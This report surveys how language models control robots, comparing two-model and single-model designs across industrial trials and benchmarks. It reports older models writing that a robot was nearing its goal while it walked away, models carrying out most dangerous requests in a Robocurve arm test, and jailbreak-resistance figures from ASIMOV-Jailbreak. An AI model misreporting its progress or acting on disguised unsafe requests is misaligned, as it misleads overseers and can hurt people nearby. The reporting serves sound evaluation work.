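The company also tried it on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz*, 2026). A reasoning model followed the workflow while the action model controlled the arms and hands (Infobae, *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas*, 2026). The success rate was 96%.

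That is a strong result for a humanoid on a real production line, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of using two models, because the trial didn't test one model alone on the same job. The order of the parts was also fixed in advance for each vehicle, so a simple script might have been able to issue the instructions. Running the same action model with such a script would show how much the reasoning model contributed.

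The figure also doesn't measure how well the robot communicated with workers, such as whether it could tell them which bracket was missing or how often it reported a tray as complete when it wasn't. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models had improved considerably during a few weeks of additional training, so some of the success probably comes from practice at this kind of work.

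The reports don't specify whether 96% refers to brackets or trays. If it refers to brackets, a tray of ten would be error-free only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), unless the robot corrected its mistakes. Infobae reports that the robot did correct gaps on its own, but doesn't say which of the two models detected them. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that closing the remaining 4% would be difficult.

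### Why developers divide the work

The usual argument for using two models is speed. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* argues that large models can't run at 200 Hz on present hardware, and that models small enough to do so can't hold the general knowledge found on the web. Both points are reasonable, but action chunks weaken the conclusion. π0.7's action model has 5 billion parameters and controls a 50 Hz robot with two or three runs a second. A large model could do the same at 200 Hz by producing longer chunks, although the robot would then react more slowly to a slipping mug. Using two models doesn't by itself remove delays, either. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so its commands must travel over a network.

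Different training data may be a more lasting reason to keep the models separate. If the talking model has its own weights, it can learn from conversations and web pages without risk to the robot's motor skills, and training on robot recordings can't damage its answers. The coaching experiment with π0.7 shows another advantage, which is that a few spoken sessions are much easier to collect than recordings of an operator steering two arms.

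Engineers can also replace one part without retraining the other. On-Device 2 is a version of Gemini Robotics 2's movement model that runs on the robot itself. Training it on 0.25 to 1.7 hours of demonstrations per task raised its success rate on a small arm called the SO101 from 6.7% to 53.3%. On a robot called Dexmate, 0.3 to 2 hours per task raised it from 24.4% to 75.6%. A talking model that issues instructions such as "pick up the mug" needs no new training for a different arm, provided that it has information about what the arm can do.

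A replacement language model can connect to the movement model and still choose unsuitable subtasks for the robot, as GPT-4 did with π0.5.

A separate talking model can also check requests before the robot moves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining the movement model with an embodied reasoning model, which can recognise a dangerous request, and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The choice of checking model can matter a lot. DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a collection of unsafe requests disguised as harmless ones. According to Infobae, the system resisted 99.5% of them with Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newer language model, and 82% with ER 2. UA.News gives 98.8% and 73.5%. The two outlets may be reporting different parts of the test, but both describe a large improvement.

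Such a check covers only the plan. If ER 2 approves "put the knife in the drawer" and the arm swings the knife past someone's hand, checking the text won't catch the mistake. To prevent that, the robot needs the low-level controllers or a talking model that can stop it in time.

### One model compared with two

Hansen and Xu tested their talking model with different partners, including a person who carried out its instructions by remote control. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the scores for ER 2 and its predecessor, ER 1.6:

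| Who or what carries out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person using remote control | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A movement model on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A movement model in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

With a person controlling the robot, ER 2 still fell 26 points short of a perfect score. No movement model was involved, so the likely causes include bad plans, unclear instructions and errors in judging when a step was complete, though the operator may also account for some of the shortfall. Replacing the person with a movement model on a real robot lowered the score by another 14 points. Better movement alone would therefore leave much of the shortfall. These tests compare different pairs, so they don't show how one model would do in place of two.

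The earlier experiments that compared one model with two gave conflicting results. Two models did better on long tasks in tests of Gemini Robotics 1.5, and ELLSA's two connected experts beat a single network, but OneTwoVLA's single model beat a separate planner and policy. In each case, the losing design had a disadvantage unrelated to the number of models, such as a smaller network or a planner with no training on that robot's tasks. The results fit the simpler explanation that a robot does better when the model writing its instructions is capable and has learned what that robot can do, which is possible with either design.

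A controlled comparison of one network with two could start from a single vision-language model and one collection of conversations, plans and robot recordings. Researchers would train one large network on everything, and two smaller ones with the same total number of parameters, one to talk and the other to move. They would give both systems the same time to respond and count false reports as well as completed tasks. They could then test the pair again, with the talking network sending the moving network its internal states along with its written instructions. If the pair did worse than the single network when using written instructions alone, but caught up once the internal states were added, the weak point would have been the written instructions rather than the use of two networks.

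## General-purpose language models that control robots

A general-purpose language model can control a robot without first being trained on robot recordings, if an engineer gives it functions that move the motors. The model receives camera images and writes tool calls. One call might name a movement function and give a position for the gripper, while another might name a messaging function and include the sentence "Which mug do you mean?" The same network chooses which call to make and writes it in ordinary text tokens.

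Gemini Robotics ER 2 also chooses between speaking and acting, but it calls a vision-language-action model to produce the movement. A general model connected directly to the motors writes the movement itself, so it uses the same vocabulary and weights for words and movements, and also chooses between them. A chat model with no robot training also keeps the language ability that such training can weaken. The disadvantage is delay, because the model has to finish one output before it starts the next, and large models are slow.

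### Moving, refusing and sending messages

In September 2026, the robotics evaluator Robocurve gave two general models control of a pair of robot arms and asked them to perform five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster or stabbing a baby doll. The models received camera images and set the arms' positions through tool calls. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab the doll. Each refusal took one run of the model, and in one case it wrote that it was unwilling to make a real robot perform a stabbing motion.

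The same network could therefore answer an instruction with either a sentence or a movement, but the models seldom used this ability well. Fable refused none of its other 80 requests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100. The doll task was the only one with a human-like target and the only one whose instruction named a violent act, so the results don't show which of these features led Fable to refuse.

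In an earlier test, Andon Labs' Butter-Bench (2025), language models had to deliver butter in an office by steering a robot vacuum cleaner with simple movement commands. They could also message people over the chat service Slack. Some steps depended on a message, such as asking where a person had gone or, before driving away, getting confirmation that the person had taken the butter. The best model scored 40%, while people controlling the robot averaged 95%. Andon Labs found the models weakest at planning routes with several steps and at social understanding.

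The models' Slack messages to people were much tidier than the text they wrote for their own use between movements, and gave readers little idea of what that text was like. When the battery was running low and the robot could not dock, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pages of comic panic in its log.

Models have since become much better at moving robots, but the later tests mostly score what the robot does, so progress in messaging is harder to establish. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. In its trials at Anthropic, a real four-legged robot had to walk to a table marked with a large blue X. Older models sometimes missed the table and wrote that they were getting closer while the robot was walking away, even though the same network chose the movements and wrote the descriptions.

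### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

Berman and colleagues tested twelve language models on simple balancing problems, a simulated quadruped (the Unitree Go2), a simulated humanoid (the Unitree G1) and a simulated Franka Panda arm. They varied how much of the movement the model had to work out:

| Method | What the model writes | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Forces for the joints, or a small movement of the gripper, at every step | Claude Opus 4.6 kept the quadruped balanced but could not make it stand up; the arm completed 0% to 5.5% of tasks |
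| Code | A Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | Several models balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds |
| Training a policy | A reward and a training plan for a new network | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for standing up |
| Using a pretrained policy | Walking directions, or corrections to another model's movements | Simple navigation worked, and the arm did far better than under direct control |

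No model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor even once.

The models were too slow to control the legged robots directly in real time. The robots need about 83 commands a second, and a model that skips extended reasoning takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one, which is 200 to 400 times too long. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model computed, so the results for direct control show what the models might do if they were much faster. Even under these conditions, the models mostly failed.

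The arm cannot fall over, so the simulator kept running in this test. At each step the model wrote seven numbers for the movement of the hand and gripper, much like the seven in an OpenVLA command. Mythos Preview did best, with a 5.5% success rate on tasks from LIBERO. VLA-0, a small model that also writes its movements as digits, reached 94.7% on LIBERO after training on demonstrations. The tests were not identical, but the gap is so large that the text format can hardly be the main obstacle. The general-purpose models lacked practice at turning what they saw into precise distances.

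Results with a movable marker support this explanation. The models could move the marker around the image from the gripper's camera to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the marker, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, although they contain similar information. For the quadruped, a compass reading in text helped every model. More reasoning before each movement usually did not help.

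In another experiment, a language model supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, and could accept, edit or replace each arm movement that MolmoAct proposed. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, MolmoAct succeeds 86% of the time by itself, and every supervisor lowered that rate. Mythos Preview lowered it more than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it too often replaced movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, however, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A supervisor that can override movements is therefore useful mainly when the policy would fail by itself, and the supervisor has to recognise those cases.

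Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with detailed descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the images, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The descriptions thus left out information that the newer models could have used, which is a small point in favour of giving the images directly to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

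### What the models commanded in the humanoid test

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested nine newer models on a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

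Each model wrote and ran programs that directed the robot, while a separate controller kept it upright (Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). This arrangement has no fixed command rate like RT-2's 1 to 3 Hz, because a program can send many commands before the model has to write anything else. The robot moved for only a small fraction of each session.

Astra succeeded in every run of four tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. These tasks were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without disturbing packages. All nine models succeeded in every run of the walking task. In the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 runs.

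Grasping was the main weakness. In 90 attempts, the nine models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had information that it was fragile.

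### The argument for robot-use agents

Phillip Isola, a professor at MIT, thinks general-purpose models could soon be competent at using robots in general. In *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), he compares a robot to the calculators, search engines and computers that language models already use as tools. Most robots today run a model that engineers have to work hard to adapt to the robot's particular body. To control a robot, a language model on a remote server needs only access to the robot's sensors and motor commands. A software update could give the model that access to a car or a factory arm that has no intelligence of its own.

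Isola concedes that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems. But he argues that the ability could spread quickly, because if one general model can use many kinds of robot body, each new version could improve all of them at once, without new recordings or new hardware. He adds that the connection between the model and the robots could be open to hackers.

He wrote this four days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose results support his view that the old objections are weakening. Robocurve had models use real robot arms to place a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and Astra in 95%. Astra specifies the positions the gripper should reach, without going through a separate robot model. It also briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and MolmoAct2.

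### Delay, fine control and cost

Delay is the most obvious objection. Astra stops for seconds at a time to compute its next movement. Robocurve also tried a harder version of the block task, in which paper covered the bowl. The general model Claude Opus 5 needed seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised robot model, according to Understanding Robots.

Some of this delay comes from the way engineers connect the model to the robot. Robocurve gave Astra new tools for changing the speed of movements and sending several commands without waiting for another run of the model. This has the same purpose as an action chunk. The task was to stand three bottles upright:

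| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The model was the same in both columns, so Laurente-Ticong recommends that companies improve the controls before paying for a better model. Even the improved version took over a minute and cost more than four dollars per bottle. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes another two-arm experiment, in which each run with Astra cost about $5. These prices may fall, but for now they are too high for most routine work.

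Toropov's experiment also suggests that a general model works much better when it chooses movements itself from camera images, despite the delay. When Astra did this, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a test of selecting the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only pick from ready-made motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test.

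Fine control has improved less than the block task suggests. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that Astra succeeded in 2 of 20 trials on a trickier Robocurve task. Its lead on RoboDojo depended on tasks that require knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra struggled with precise tasks like inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. Astra would have lost first place if RoboDojo had included a few more tasks of that kind.

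The robot's body also makes control harder. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from late November 2026, has 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. With freely floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. With a simulated two-armed robot, whose arms can reach only certain positions, none of the nine models completed any (Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*). Fable also completed 46 of 80 short tasks cut from longer jobs. Because every step of a job has to succeed, a model that is moderately reliable at each step is unlikely to finish the whole job.

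### What still passes to a separate controller

These tests divide the work of controlling a robot in quite different ways. HomeBody, the Stanford and Caltech system in the last row, connects Astra to a real Unitree G1.

| Test | What the language model specifies | What produces the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped navigation (Berman and colleagues) | Speed and direction | A pretrained walking policy |
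| Humanoid tasks (Artificial Analysis) | Programs that direct the robot | Those programs, with a separate controller for balance |
| Dangerous tasks (Robocurve) | Positions of the arms | The arms' own control software |
| HomeBody | One of five skills, and where to apply it | Software on a laptop |

Gu and colleagues (2026) ask in *HomeBody* whether a robot still needs a vision-language-action model between the language model and its motor skills. Their robot collected coffee bags and threw away spoiled cartons in a kitchen it had not seen before. When someone asked for their medicine, Astra searched its stored images to locate it, and the robot fetched it from a drawer. The researchers did no further policy training for this. Their results show that the vision-language-action model is sometimes unnecessary, but two tasks in one laboratory kitchen are too few to establish how often.

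People had to engineer these skills, and general models depend heavily on such work. In CaP-X, a test in which twelve models wrote control programs for robots, even the best failed without human-designed building blocks (The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*). More computation and repeated attempts narrowed the gap. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) finds general agents sufficient for tasks that consist mostly of deliberate planning, a category that excludes much manual work.

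In the newest results, one general model can hold the conversation, choose the next step and specify the movement for slow tasks on a fixed arm. This weakens one argument for a separate movement module, because a general model no longer has to leave every gripper position to a network trained on robot recordings.

They weaken the argument from speed much less. Berman and colleagues measured 5 to 15 seconds for a typical turn with an image and no extended reasoning. A model would have to respond roughly 12 to 38 times faster to finish one turn in the 0.4 seconds before a falling mug lands. Faster computers would help, but outside estimates put GPT-6 Astra at trillions of parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.

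Roboticists disagree about what will happen next. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, expects robots to keep a small model on board, partly because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and the internet connection can fail.

A large model could also write the fast controller, as the models did for the quadruped. Separate programs would then handle speech and movement at different speeds, though one network would have produced both the sentences and the code. So far, controllers written this way have worked better on four-legged robots than on two-legged ones.

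HomeBody's robot stands still while Astra, the language model, computes. If the robot's hand closes on nothing, it first tries another grip or changes where it stands, and it reports the problem to Astra only if that fails (Berliner Zeitung). Astra can then determine what the person is told about a failed grasp, but it may receive the report only after the robot has tried again.
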